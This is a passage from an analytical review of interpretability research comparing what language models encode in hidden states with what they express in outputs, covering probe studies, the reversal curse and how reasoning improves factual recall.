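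The training and test questions shared no subjects or objects, so the probe should not have been able to learn the test facts from its training. To check this, the researchers trained classifiers on the text alone and on the model's input vectors for each word. These classifiers were right about 50% of the time on balanced test answers, the same as guessing, while the probe was right 64.0% of the time.

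### A bus and an engine

One test question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The table gives the scores for Gemma's candidate answers.

| Answer | Correct | Probability | Length-normalised | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
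| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two correct answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs. By probability, "Volvo" ranks above every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" ranks above none, so K is 3/8. Length normalisation also puts "BMW Group" just above "Volvo", which lowers K to 2/8. With P(True), "Volvo Buses" ranks above three wrong answers and ties with "BMW Group", and a tie doesn't count. "Volvo" ranks above two, so K is 5/8. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, although "Volvo Buses" never appeared in the 1,000 samples.

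The example shows how the measure works, but it is weak evidence that Gemma knows who makes the bus. A method that preferred answers sharing a word with the question would also score 8/8.

### How large the gap is

The probe had a higher average K than the best external method for every combination of the three main models and four relations. The relative gap was 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama. The average gap was about 40%, equivalent to K rising from 0.5 to 0.7. In a smaller test with 200 samples per question, the gap for the post-trained Qwen3-32B was 12.5%. P(True) was always the best external method, and Llama's gap is small because P(True) did especially well for that model.

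For 56% of questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. The probe still ranked the added correct answer above every wrong one in 9% of all questions, or about one in six of those the model never answered correctly. The figure was 7.2% when counting only cases where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1%.

A probe that had only learned to detect probable answers would have ranked these correct answers near the bottom. But the study's probe might have learned to recognise the names of real authors, for example, while some of the sampled names belonged to nobody. It could then rank the right author first even if the model did not connect that author with the book. One could test this by adding the correct answer from a different authorship question to the candidates and checking how often the probe ranks it first. Gekhman and colleagues do not report such a test. It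 would be useful because the probe of Villuri and colleagues still did fairly well on the logic task without seeing the premises.

The researchers also used the scores to choose one answer from the 1,000 samples. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
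| Most common sample | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| Most probable sample | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Highest probe score | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Highest probe score, with the right answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
| At least one correct sample | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

The probe improved on greedy decoding by 2.5 percentage points on average, and choosing the most probable sample gave nearly half of that gain without access to hidden states. Adding the right answer raised the average to 32.0%. This requires already knowing the answer, but it suggests what better sampling might achieve. In about 21% of questions (last row), the probe ranked a wrong answer above a correct one that the model had produced.

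A large gap in K did not lead to a large gain in accuracy. Gemma had the largest gap but gained only 1.0 point over greedy decoding, while Llama had the smallest gap of the three and gained 3.3 points. This can happen because accuracy depends only on the top-ranked answer. Suppose two correct answers rank first and last, with three wrong ones between them. K is 3/6, and the top answer is right. If a wrong answer ranks first, followed by both correct ones and then the other two wrong ones, K is 4/6 but the top answer is wrong.

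### What else could produce the gap

A threshold error cannot explain the gap, because adding the same amount to every answer's score leaves K unchanged. The study calculated P(True) from just two tokens, meaning "correct" and "incorrect", so ranking answers by P(True) gives the same order as ranking them by the margin between those tokens. The probe therefore beat the same kind of margin baseline that accounted for most of the result on the logic task.

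The choice of candidate answers puts the model's own probabilities at a disadvantage. The model had sampled the wrong answers itself, so they tend to be probable, while for most questions the researchers added the dataset's answer because the model had never produced it. This affects P(True) less directly, so the gap between the probe and P(True) is the better evidence.

Recognising an answer can also be easier than producing it. Someone who can't recall an actor's name may still pick it out of a list. The probe uses a hidden state computed after the network has processed the whole answer, and the network may have made the connection only at that point. A high probe score for "Volvo Buses" is evidence that the model can recognise the answer, but it does not show that the answer was in the hidden states when the model began to reply. P(True) has the same advantage, which probably explains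 much of its lead over the other external methods.

The probe's advantage over P(True) may come partly from its training on 2,000 labelled questions, since the external methods had no labelled data. The probe could not learn the test facts from these labels, but it could learn to correct for biases, such as a preference for famous names. A fairer comparison would give the external methods the same labels, for instance by training a classifier on several output scores.

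The study tried only three external methods, although its definition requires the probe to beat every such method. For example, it did not try the PMI ratio of Holtzman and colleagues, which ranks answers much better than total probability on some tests.

The definition is very hard to meet if taken literally. The model calculates its logits from the final hidden state with a fixed linear map, and there are many more logits than numbers in the hidden state. Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, calculates 152,064 logits from a hidden state of 3,584 numbers. Someone with the full list of output probabilities could therefore normally work backwards to the final hidden state, at least as the network scales it for output, and apply a probe to it. This would count as an external method. Gekhman and colleagues found that probes on the last layers did only slightly worse than the best ones, so it would probably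 close most of the gap.

The study is therefore good evidence that a trained readout can rank answers better than the usual ways of asking a model, but much weaker evidence that the knowledge is missing from the full set of output probabilities.

### Evidence from base models

Gekhman and colleagues chose post-trained models because those are the ones people use. They suggest that post-training may cause part of the gap by concentrating probability on one answer, making a previously plausible correct answer very unlikely. Post-training may also favour fluent answers over accurate ones. If so, base models should have a smaller gap, but the study did not include any.

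Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) ran the closest test on base models in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. They sampled 30 answers to each question and used a probe to choose the one most likely to be correct. They tested the base and post-trained versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on general-knowledge questions (TriviaQA), mathematics problems and Winobias, which tests whether a model can tell whom a pronoun refers to despite gender stereotypes. Each cell of the table gives the accuracy of the most common answer, then the accuracy of the probe's choice, in per cent.

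| Model | General knowledge | Mathematics | Winobias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 65 → 62 | 49 → 60 | 62 → 83 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 68 → 68 | 62 → 70 | 66 → 84 |
| Mistral-7B, post-trained | 67 → 71 | 57 → 70 | 77 → 79 |
| Llama-3-8B, post-trained | 71 → 73 | 91 → 91 | 76 → 83 |

On general knowledge, the probe did not improve on the most common answer for either base model, but it beat it by 4 and 2 points for the post-trained models. This fits the idea that post-training creates some of the gap for facts, although two pairs of models are not much evidence.

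On mathematics and Winobias, the probe improved the base models' accuracy by 8 to 21 points. These gains may come from information that the models did not express. But the researchers trained each probe on labelled examples of the same task, so it could also have learned to correct a consistent error, such as relying on a stereotype.

Orgad and colleagues emphasise questions they selected because a model usually gives the same wrong answer but occasionally gives the right one. When they asked the post-trained Mistral which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, it answered Caerleon 29 times and Blaenavon once, and the probe correctly chose Blaenavon. For the base Mistral, the probe chose correctly on 27% of such questions, compared with 20% for a random choice. On questions that the base model mostly got right, the probe was correct 91% of the time, compared with 98%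 for greedy decoding.

### What error detectors detect

The probes in this experiment were trained to predict whether an answer the model had written was correct. They worked best on the hidden state at the answer itself, such as the word "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For the post-trained Mistral on general knowledge, the probe had an AUC of 0.85 there, compared with 0.75 for the best method using output scores.

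The detectors did much worse on tasks they had not been trained on. Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each of ten datasets and tested it on the others. They replaced any AUC below 0.5 with 1 minus that value, so the fact that most AUCs were above 0.5 is not evidence of success. Even with this adjustment, the probes rarely did better than a method that used only the logits. The exceptions were mostly pairs of tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. The base models showed broadly the same pattern.

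Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several signals of truth, each specific to a skill, rather than a universal one. The probes might instead have learned features peculiar to their datasets. Either way, the probes fail Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity condition. A researcher can't train one on questions with known answers and assume it will work on a different kind of question.

A probe may also detect errors from the model's uncertainty alone. Orgad and colleagues trained other probes to predict how a model's 30 answers to a general-knowledge question would vary. For the two base models, the probes identified questions with more than ten different answers with AUCs of about 0.90. For questions where the model kept giving the same wrong answer, the AUC was only 0.59. Probes on the hidden states could therefore detect fairly well when a base model was guessing, but only poorly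 when it was consistently wrong.

K is less prone to this problem because it compares answers to the same question, so difficulty is held constant. For probes that predict whether a model will answer correctly, *Masked by Consensus* (2026) describes a useful control, which is to train probes on other models' hidden states for the same questions. If those probes predict the first model's errors equally well, the original probe is probably detecting hard questions rather than anything particular to that model.

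### What a probe learns from its own training

A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They tested probes that label words as nouns, verbs and other parts of speech, using the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model with no post-training. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which it kept wherever it appeared. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which label goes with which word. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

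selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, so its selectivity was 26.0. A small neural network with one hidden layer was 97.3% accurate on the real labels but 92.8% on the random ones, a selectivity of 4.5. Its slightly higher accuracy on the real labels is therefore no evidence that it found more grammar in ELMo. This is one reason researchers usually prefer linear probes. But a linear probe also reached 96.3% on the hidden states of an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors as input, so high accuracy alone is weak evidence of what a model has learned.

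*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels comes from the probe alone. Any labelling of words is easier to memorise when the hidden states preserve each word's identity. Hewitt and Liang's results support this objection, since their linear probe's accuracy on random labels was 71% at ELMo's first layer and 65% at its second. Selectivity is best treated as a property of both the probe and the hidden states.

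Random labels remain a standard control, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends them. But they mainly detect memorisation, which helps only when the same items appear in training and testing. Gekhman and colleagues used different subjects and objects for training and testing, so memorising labels would not have helped.

The greater danger for probes of truth is a shortcut that also works on new examples, and a control has to target that shortcut. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a written chain of reasoning will produce the right answer when copied into a run without reasoning. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One of the paper's controls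 shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can still use position, so any advantage the original probe has over it must come from something else.

### A gap that a word-based classifier mostly closes

Comparing a probe with a classifier that sees only the text can change how large the gap between hidden states and output appears. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) studied whether four post-trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters can tell what a user's request requires. It labelled each request by whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes something, such as by making a booking.

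Choo and colleagues used linear probes to predict three labels for each request from the models' hidden states before the reply. The probes got all three labels right for 92.5% to 94.8% of 920 test requests. When the researchers gave the models the definitions and four examples and asked for the labels, the models got all three right only 54% to 69% of the time.

However, the probes had learned from 1,600 labelled requests. A classifier trained on the same requests, using only short sequences of words and letters and no language model, was 86.0% accurate. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the probe scored 94.0% and the prompt 68.0%, so the text classifier beat the prompt by 18 points, compared with 26 for the probe. Most of the probe's advantage could therefore come from having 1,600 examples when the prompt had only four.

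The results for individual labels also support this. Llama's prompted answers were 98.0% accurate on whether a request changes something, about one point below the probe, but only 78.8% accurate on whether it needs outside information, compared with 97.3% for the probe. The second category is less clearly defined. For instance, "Which department has the largest number of employees?" counts as needing outside information even though the user might have supplied the figures earlier. A probe can learn from labelled examples how the researchers decided such cases.

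The remaining gap suggests that the hidden states contain more than word patterns. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probes got all three labels right 58% to 62% of the time, compared with 36% to 39% for the text classifiers. One of these requests mentions a report titled "Current Stock", which sounds like live data, but the request already includes the number needed to answer it. The probes' accuracy fell from over 92%, which shows that they too rely partly on surface clues. Choo and colleagues did not test whether the models use this information when they choose a tool.

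### Information a model contains but may not use

A probe can decode information that has no effect on the model's answers. Suppose the final hidden state consists of two numbers, a and b, and the model answers YES whenever a is positive. If b is 1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one, a probe that reads b has an AUC of 1, but changing b would leave every answer the same. At lower layers, a number like b might influence the answer through later computation, so researchers have to edit it and check whether the answer changes.

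Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried such edits on a medical task in *Interpretability without actionability*. They used 400 patient messages and case descriptions. Physicians had labelled 144 of these as hazards, such as an emergency or a dangerous combination of drugs. The post-trained Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct wrote advice on each case, and a program counted a hazard as detected if the advice contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". By this count, the model detected 65 hazards (45.1%). A linear probe on its hidden states separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUC of 98.2%.

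The paper subtracts one figure from the other and reports a gap of 53 percentage points between knowledge and action, but the two measures aren't comparable. The 45.1% is the share of hazards detected at one threshold, regardless of false alarms, while an AUC covers every threshold and accounts for them. Accuracy allows a direct comparison. The probe classified about 96% of the 400 cases correctly, and the model's advice was right for about 70%, a gap of 26 points.

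Part of this gap arose because the program that classified the advice missed phrases such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a better version, the detection rate rose to 72.9%, so in about half of the 79 apparent misses the model had recommended action using different wording.

The probe's AUC is also hard to interpret. A single physician wrote half of the cases, and 66% of those were hazards. The other half were real messages from patients' records, and only 6% of those were hazards. A probe that detected only where a case came from would have an AUC of about 0.83. The actual probe already reached 0.96 at the lowest layer, where the network has done little processing, so its success probably comes largely from the wording of the cases. On the logic task, by contrast, probes on the first few layers did little better than chance. Testing the probe on the physician-written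 cases alone would remove the clue about the source, but the paper does not report this test.

To try to correct the misses, Basu and colleagues subtracted the average hidden state for missed hazards from the average for detected ones, then added the resulting vector to the hidden state as the model generated text. At low strength, the edit corrected 5 of the 79 misses and undid 5 of the 65 detections, no better than adding a random vector. At ten times that strength, it corrected 19 misses and undid 4 detections. This was the best result of any method they tried, but it left 76% of the apparent misses uncorrected.

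Basu and colleagues also broke the hidden states down into thousands of separate features and found 3,695 that were associated with hazards. They adjusted the 20 most relevant features to match the levels typical of detected hazards. This changed none of the model's verdicts. They suggest that later layers compensated for the edit, but the edit may also have been too weak to affect them.

Another attempt used Steerling-8B, which was released as a base model and passes its computation through a layer of named medical concepts. Changing the concepts related to hazards worked no better than changing random ones. However, before any changes, the model flagged 35% of hazards and 30% of harmless cases, so it was barely doing the task, and there was no evidence that it held the missing knowledge.

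These results show that a highly accurate probe does not automatically give researchers a way to correct a model. They do not show whether Qwen uses the information the probe decoded. The best edit moved hidden states from missed towards detected hazards, a direction that overlapped only partly with the one separating hazards from harmless cases (cosine similarity 0.50, where 1 means the same direction). Editing the hidden states along the probe's own direction would be a more direct test.

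The paper also measures the edits' effects only on hazards. An edit that made the model recommend urgent care to everyone would correct all 79 misses and undo no detections, so the results should also include the edits' effects on the 256 harmless cases. Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe as a separate monitor that flags cases for a person to review. That could work even if the model does not use the information, provided the probe is also accurate on messages from a single source.

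## Facts a model has stored but cannot recall on request

A model may fail to answer a question because the wording does not activate a fact stored in its weights. To show this, researchers need evidence that the model stored the fact and separate evidence that it cannot recall the fact on request. Both are easiest to get when researchers control all of the model's training data.

### Biographies a model could recite but not use

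Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each. Anya Briar Forger's biography gives her date of birth, birthplace, university, subject, employer and city of work, in that order. They drew these details at random, except that the city depended on the employer, so knowing Anya's university didn't help predict where she worked. They trained a 124-million-parameter network from scratch on the biographies alone, then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it on the other half. The network had no other post-training.

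When each person had only one biography, with the details always in the same order, the network learned the text almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each detail with over 99% accuracy. But it correctly answered only 9.7% of the questions about the other half of the people, although it had been trained on their biographies hundreds of times. More than half of its correct answers were dates of birth, which directly followed the name in the text. It got those right 33% of the time. A network with 682 million parameters failed in the same way.

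Allen-Zhu and Li used nearly linear probes to find where in a biography the network could identify each detail. For the employer, the probe was about 2% accurate, no better than guessing, until the words immediately before the employer's name, where its accuracy rose to almost 100%. The network had linked the employer to all the preceding text, including the date of birth and the university, and not to Anya's name. A question that contained only her name therefore didn't give the network enough information to recall the employer.

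When each person had five biographies that differed in wording and sentence order, accuracy on the same test rose to 96.6%, and the probes could identify nearly every detail straight after the name. Varying only the wording across the five biographies gave 41%, and varying only the sentence order gave 70%. Shuffling the sentences probably helps because the name is then the only thing that always comes before the employer.

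How the network stored one person's details also depended on the other text in its training data. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people with five varied biographies each and fine-tuned the network on questions about these added people. Accuracy on questions about the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their biographies had not changed. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books did not produce this gain. Including the questions about half of the people in the pretraining text also raised accuracy, to 86.6% on the other half with a single biography each.

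Anya's employer counts as an encoded fact in all these networks because they can reproduce it in her biography. But the network trained on one biography per person has stored something closer to "this text continues with this company" than to "Anya works for this company". It could probably still answer by reciting the biography first, since each sentence makes the next one predictable. Fine-tuning it to answer immediately prevents this.

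These networks are tiny, but *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses the same biographies and cites evidence that small networks trained on them store and use facts much as large models do. Well-known facts appear on the web in many wordings, while an obscure fact may appear only once, so we should expect large models to have trouble recalling obscure facts even when they have stored them.

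### The reversal curse

A model trained on many wordings of a fact may still fail to recall it if the name and description always appear in the same order. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 base models on invented facts, such as "the composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". They stated each fact in 30 ways but always in the same order. The largest model was 96.7% accurate when a question gave the description and asked for the name, as in the training text, but only 0.1% accurate when a question gave the name and asked for the description. Training the model on other facts in both orders did not help.

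Berglund and colleagues also compared the probabilities the model assigned to candidate answers, a test that often reveals knowledge that sampling misses. For facts the model had learned with the name first, it assigned the correct name no higher probability, given the description, than a random name from the training set. Yet GPT-4 could easily reverse a fact that was in its prompt, so the failure concerns facts learned in training rather than the logic of reversing a sentence.

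The pattern also appeared with real facts, but it was weaker. GPT-4, a post-trained model, could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. The Llama-1 base models were also much better at naming the parent, so the asymmetry does not require post-training. These results are less direct evidence than those from invented facts, because nobody outside the companies knows how often each order appeared in the training text.

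Researchers have since found several ways to remedy the reversal curse by changing how models are trained. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, without reversing the words within names. They argue that even training on the entire internet does not solve the problem, because many facts are too rare to appear in both orders. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports success from adding regularising examples to the training data.

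Training that helps a model recall a fact in reverse may work by storing the fact a second time. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the base model Gemma-3 4B still scored close to 0% on reversed facts after ordinary fine-tuning. Hiding some words and training the model to restore them raised the post-trained version's accuracy to 45.0% on invented celebrities. Accuracy fell to 0% if the training never required the model to predict the entity that came first in the original sentence. The hidden states for the two directions of a fact remained far apart, and a linear probe could not distinguish a fact and its reverse from two unrelated facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the model probably stores the two directions separately, although they could not rule out a non-linear connection. If they are right, a model trained on only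 one direction has no stored link in the other direction for it to recall.

### Sorting 2,150 facts into five profiles

For the largest models, researchers usually have neither the weights nor the training text. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for either by testing whether a model can reproduce a fact in the context where that fact probably first appeared in its training. The paper tests 13 post-trained models from Google and OpenAI on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, which almost every large model has been trained on.

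One of the facts is that three former members of the band Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. Two tasks test whether a model has encoded this fact. In one, the model reads the Wikipedia text up to the bassist's name and continues it. In the other, it reads nearly the same text and then answers who the bassist was. Four other questions test recall without the Wikipedia text. Two ask for the bassist in different wordings, and two reverse the fact by asking which band Paterson formed.

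Each model responded eight times to each item, and another language model graded the responses. The grade for an item was

correct responses / (correct responses + incorrect responses),

and a model passed if this was above 0.5. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of the two encoding tasks, and as known if it passes all four recall questions. The researchers tested recall with and without "thinking", which is text that a model writes to itself before answering. They tested encoding only without thinking, so that a model could not work out the missing name by reasoning.

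These tests sort the facts into five profiles. The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for four of the models.

| Profile | Encoded | Known | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma3-27B | Gemma3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
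| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |

Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall 25% to 33% of them according to the paper's introduction, or 26% to 34% according to its results. With thinking, they failed to recall 11% to 12%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the best models have stored nearly all of these facts and that most of their remaining errors are failures of recall.

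Their figures suggest that larger models recall a greater share of the facts they have encoded. Without thinking, Gemma3-1B recalled 6% of its encoded facts, and the 4B, 12B and 27B models in the same family recalled 24%, 37% and 47%. The researchers nevertheless argue that making a model larger improves encoding but not necessarily recall, because recall failures make up a growing share of the larger models' errors. That share grows mainly because larger models have encoded many more facts that they could fail to recall.

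### How much of the gap comes from the definitions

A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tasks, but it counts as known only if the model passes all four of four tasks. Suppose a model had an independent 80% chance of passing each task, with or without the Wikipedia text. The share of facts encoded would be 1 − 0.2² = 96%, and the share known would be 0.8⁴ = 41%. The model would appear to have a serious recall problem even though the original context made no difference to its chance of passing.

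GPT-5's results look a lot like this. It knew 61.8% of the facts without thinking, about what we would expect if it had an independent 89% chance of passing each question. The same chance on the two encoding tasks would give an encoding rate of 98.7%, slightly above the measured 95.3%. So the gap between 61.8% and 95.3% is not by itself evidence that the model recalls facts less well without the original text.

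A model that has learned a fact well will tend to pass every question about it, so passes are not independent. If a model always passed or failed both wordings of a question together, the four questions would act as two, and a pass rate of 80% would mean that 64% of facts counted as known. Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of wording in 104 statistical tests, which suggests that awkward phrasing does not explain the failures. But those tests compared overall pass rates, and a model can have the same pass rate on two wordings while failing on different facts.

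The study's other checks show that its results do not depend on the threshold, the grader or the number of samples. Encoding stayed close to its ceiling, and recall failures stayed common, even when a pass required more than 99% of the graded responses to be correct. A grader based on a different model agreed on 98.2% of responses, and eight responses per item were enough to keep the measured pass rates stable to within half a percentage point. None of these checks addresses the difference between requiring one pass and requiring four.

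Scoring the direct and reversed questions separately gives a fairer picture of recall. Among the facts it had encoded, GPT-5 passed both wordings of the direct question for 82.9% and both wordings of the reversed question for 74.0%. It therefore failed to recall about 17% of encoded facts when the question followed the order of the source, compared with about 35% when it had to pass all four questions. Even the 17% figure depends on a stricter standard for recall than for encoding, because a fact counted as encoded if GPT-5 passed one of two questions but as recalled only if it passed both. A like-for-like test would compare results on the same question with and without the Wikipedia text.

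The definitions also affect the result on rare facts. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed and most-viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. Without thinking, it recalled 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of 21 points. They infer that rare facts are mostly present but hard to reach. However, if the model had an independent 89% chance of passing each task on a rare fact and a 96% chance on a popular one, it would encode about 99% of the rare facts and know 63% of them, and it would encode nearly 100% of the popular facts and know 85%. A modest difference in how well the model had learned the facts could therefore produce most of this pattern.

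The high encoding rate for rare facts still shows that the model can produce nearly all of them when given the right text, so few of its failures come from having no trace of the fact. Guessing from the text probably explains only part of the high rate. Gemma3-1B received the same text and encoded only 14% of the facts, although a stronger model would make better guesses.

### Recognising the answer to a reversed question

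Calderon and colleagues also gave the models multiple-choice versions of the questions. Models were usually worse at reversed questions when they had to produce the answer, but not when they could choose from four options, where the reversed version was easier for 9 of the 13 models. Calderon and colleagues argue that the models must have learned the link in both directions, since otherwise they would fail in either format. They conclude that the reversal curse is a failure of recall.

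But a model can answer the multiple-choice version using only the original direction, from band to bassist. The options for the band that Paterson formed are Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. With these names in the prompt, the model only has to recall each band's bassist and check for a match, and the Wikipedia page presents the fact in that order. The multiple-choice results are therefore good evidence that the model has stored the link from band to bassist, but weak evidence that it has stored the reverse link. The results of Coda-Forno and colleagues give some reason to doubt that a model that stores the first link automatically stores the second.

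Either way, a model that can answer in one direction has encoded the fact, but a user who asks in the other direction may not get it. The disagreement matters more for fixing this, because a better prompt might be enough if the reverse link exists. Otherwise, the model needs new training or a way to reach the answer through the direction it has learned, such as listing candidate bands and checking each one.

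### Reasoning before answering

Writing out intermediate steps can help a model recall a name as well as solve a mathematics problem, though it is less obvious why. In the models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that Calderon and colleagues classed as encoded but not directly known, compared with at most about 20% of the facts that the models had not encoded. They take this as evidence that thinking mainly helps to retrieve stored facts. The comparison is suggestive, but the unencoded facts, which a model cannot produce even with the Wikipedia text, are probably harder in other ways too. They also made up only about 2% of the facts for Gemini-3-Pro and 5% for GPT-5.

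Thinking raised Gemini-3-Pro's recall of rare facts by 20.1 points and of popular facts by 11.3 points. But popular facts had less room for improvement, and thinking recovered about 73% of the popular facts that the model had failed to recall, compared with 55% of the rare ones. For GPT-5, thinking reduced the gap between direct and reversed questions from 9 points to 2.

Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found similar gains on trivia questions. With reasoning, accuracy rose from 45.2% to 60.1% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 41.4% to 55.1% for Olmo-3-7B-Think, both post-trained models. A model with 1.5 billion parameters gained only about one point. The researchers turned reasoning off by forcing the models to leave their reasoning section empty. This may be unnatural for models trained to reason, so the comparison could exaggerate the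 benefit.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, avoided much of this problem by using Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B, post-trained models with a built-in switch for reasoning. They used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, and 1,000 about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, the same four relations as in *Inside-Out*, the earlier study in which some correct answers never appeared in 1,000 samples. For each question, they sampled 100 answers with reasoning on and 100 with it off.

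Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both sets of questions, and the advantage often grew with k. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, pass@k nearly doubled at some values of k. If reasoning had only made already common answers more common, the curves with and without reasoning should have moved closer together as k increased. A wider range of guesses could also raise pass@100, especially on questions about years, but it would not explain why accuracy on single answers improved too, or why Calderon and colleagues found that models trained to reason answered correctly more consistently when they reasoned.

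Reasoning does not seem to help mainly by breaking questions into steps. About 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions need only one fact, and reasoning did not help measurably more on the others. There were only about 100 of those, so the test could have missed a moderate difference.

### Filler text and related facts

Gekhman and colleagues tested two explanations on Gemini-2.5-Flash. One is that writing more text gives the network more computation before it answers. To test this, they replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on single answers rose from 0.206 without reasoning to 0.262 on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 0.457 to 0.554 on the other set. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so switching on the reasoning mode did not explain the whole gain.

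Filler tokens can help because the network computes new hidden states for every token, even a meaningless one, and can use this extra computation to answer the question. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit increased with the amount of filler up to about 2,048 tokens and then declined.

On nearly the same questions, the model scored 27.9% and 56.9% with its real reasoning. Filler therefore seems to account for most of the improvement in single answers. But over repeated samples, no amount of filler matched real reasoning, so what the model writes must also matter.

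The other explanation is that the model primes itself by recalling related facts. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues extracted the factual statements from the model's reasoning and removed any that repeated the question or linked it to the correct answer or the model's own answer. They then gave the model the remaining statements as context, with reasoning turned off. This recovered most of the pass@k gain and worked considerably better than filler of the same length. A stricter filter that removed every mention of the answer weakened the effect, but the facts still worked clearly better than the filler, so leaked answers are unlikely to explain the whole gain.

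For example, without reasoning, the model named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning, it listed all ten kings and correctly answered Birendra. With reasoning off, it still answered correctly when the researchers gave it that list without the statement about the tenth king.

*From Storage to Access* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) turned a similar idea into a training method. It used reinforcement learning to train post-trained models to state connecting facts, which a separate model without this training then used to answer questions. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, accuracy on HotpotQA, whose questions combine several facts, rose from 32.7% to 40.9%. Because a connecting fact can contain the answer itself, this result is better evidence that training can improve recall than that related facts prime the answer.

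### When the model invents the related facts

When a model generates its own context, false statements in that context can also lead it to a wrong answer. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check every factual statement in the reasoning. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was correct 41.4% of the time when all the statements were true and 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. On the other set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

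Hard questions probably produce both more false statements and more wrong answers, so the researchers also compared true and false reasoning within each question. They plotted the success rate with false statements against the rate with only true ones and fitted a line. Its slope was 0.84 on one set and 0.86 on the other. They take a slope below 1 as evidence that false statements do harm.

This is weaker evidence than it appears, because random error in the horizontal values flattens a fitted line even when there is no effect. Some rates came from as few as ten samples. If the true rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1 and every horizontal value came from ten samples, the expected slope would be 0.83 even with no harm. With 50 samples each, it would be 0.96.

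Selecting samples avoids this problem because each average covers the same questions. On SimpleQA-Verified, accuracy was 30.2% when the researchers kept only samples whose reasoning contained facts, and 31.3% when they also required all the facts to be true. On the other set, accuracy rose from 58.4% to 59.8%. The harm from false statements therefore looks real but much smaller than in the raw comparison. Some of the difference may not be harm at all, since a model confused about a subject could produce both a false statement and a wrong answer without one causing the other. Inserting false statements into otherwise sound reasoning would directly test whether they cause wrong answers.

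### Retrieval or new computation

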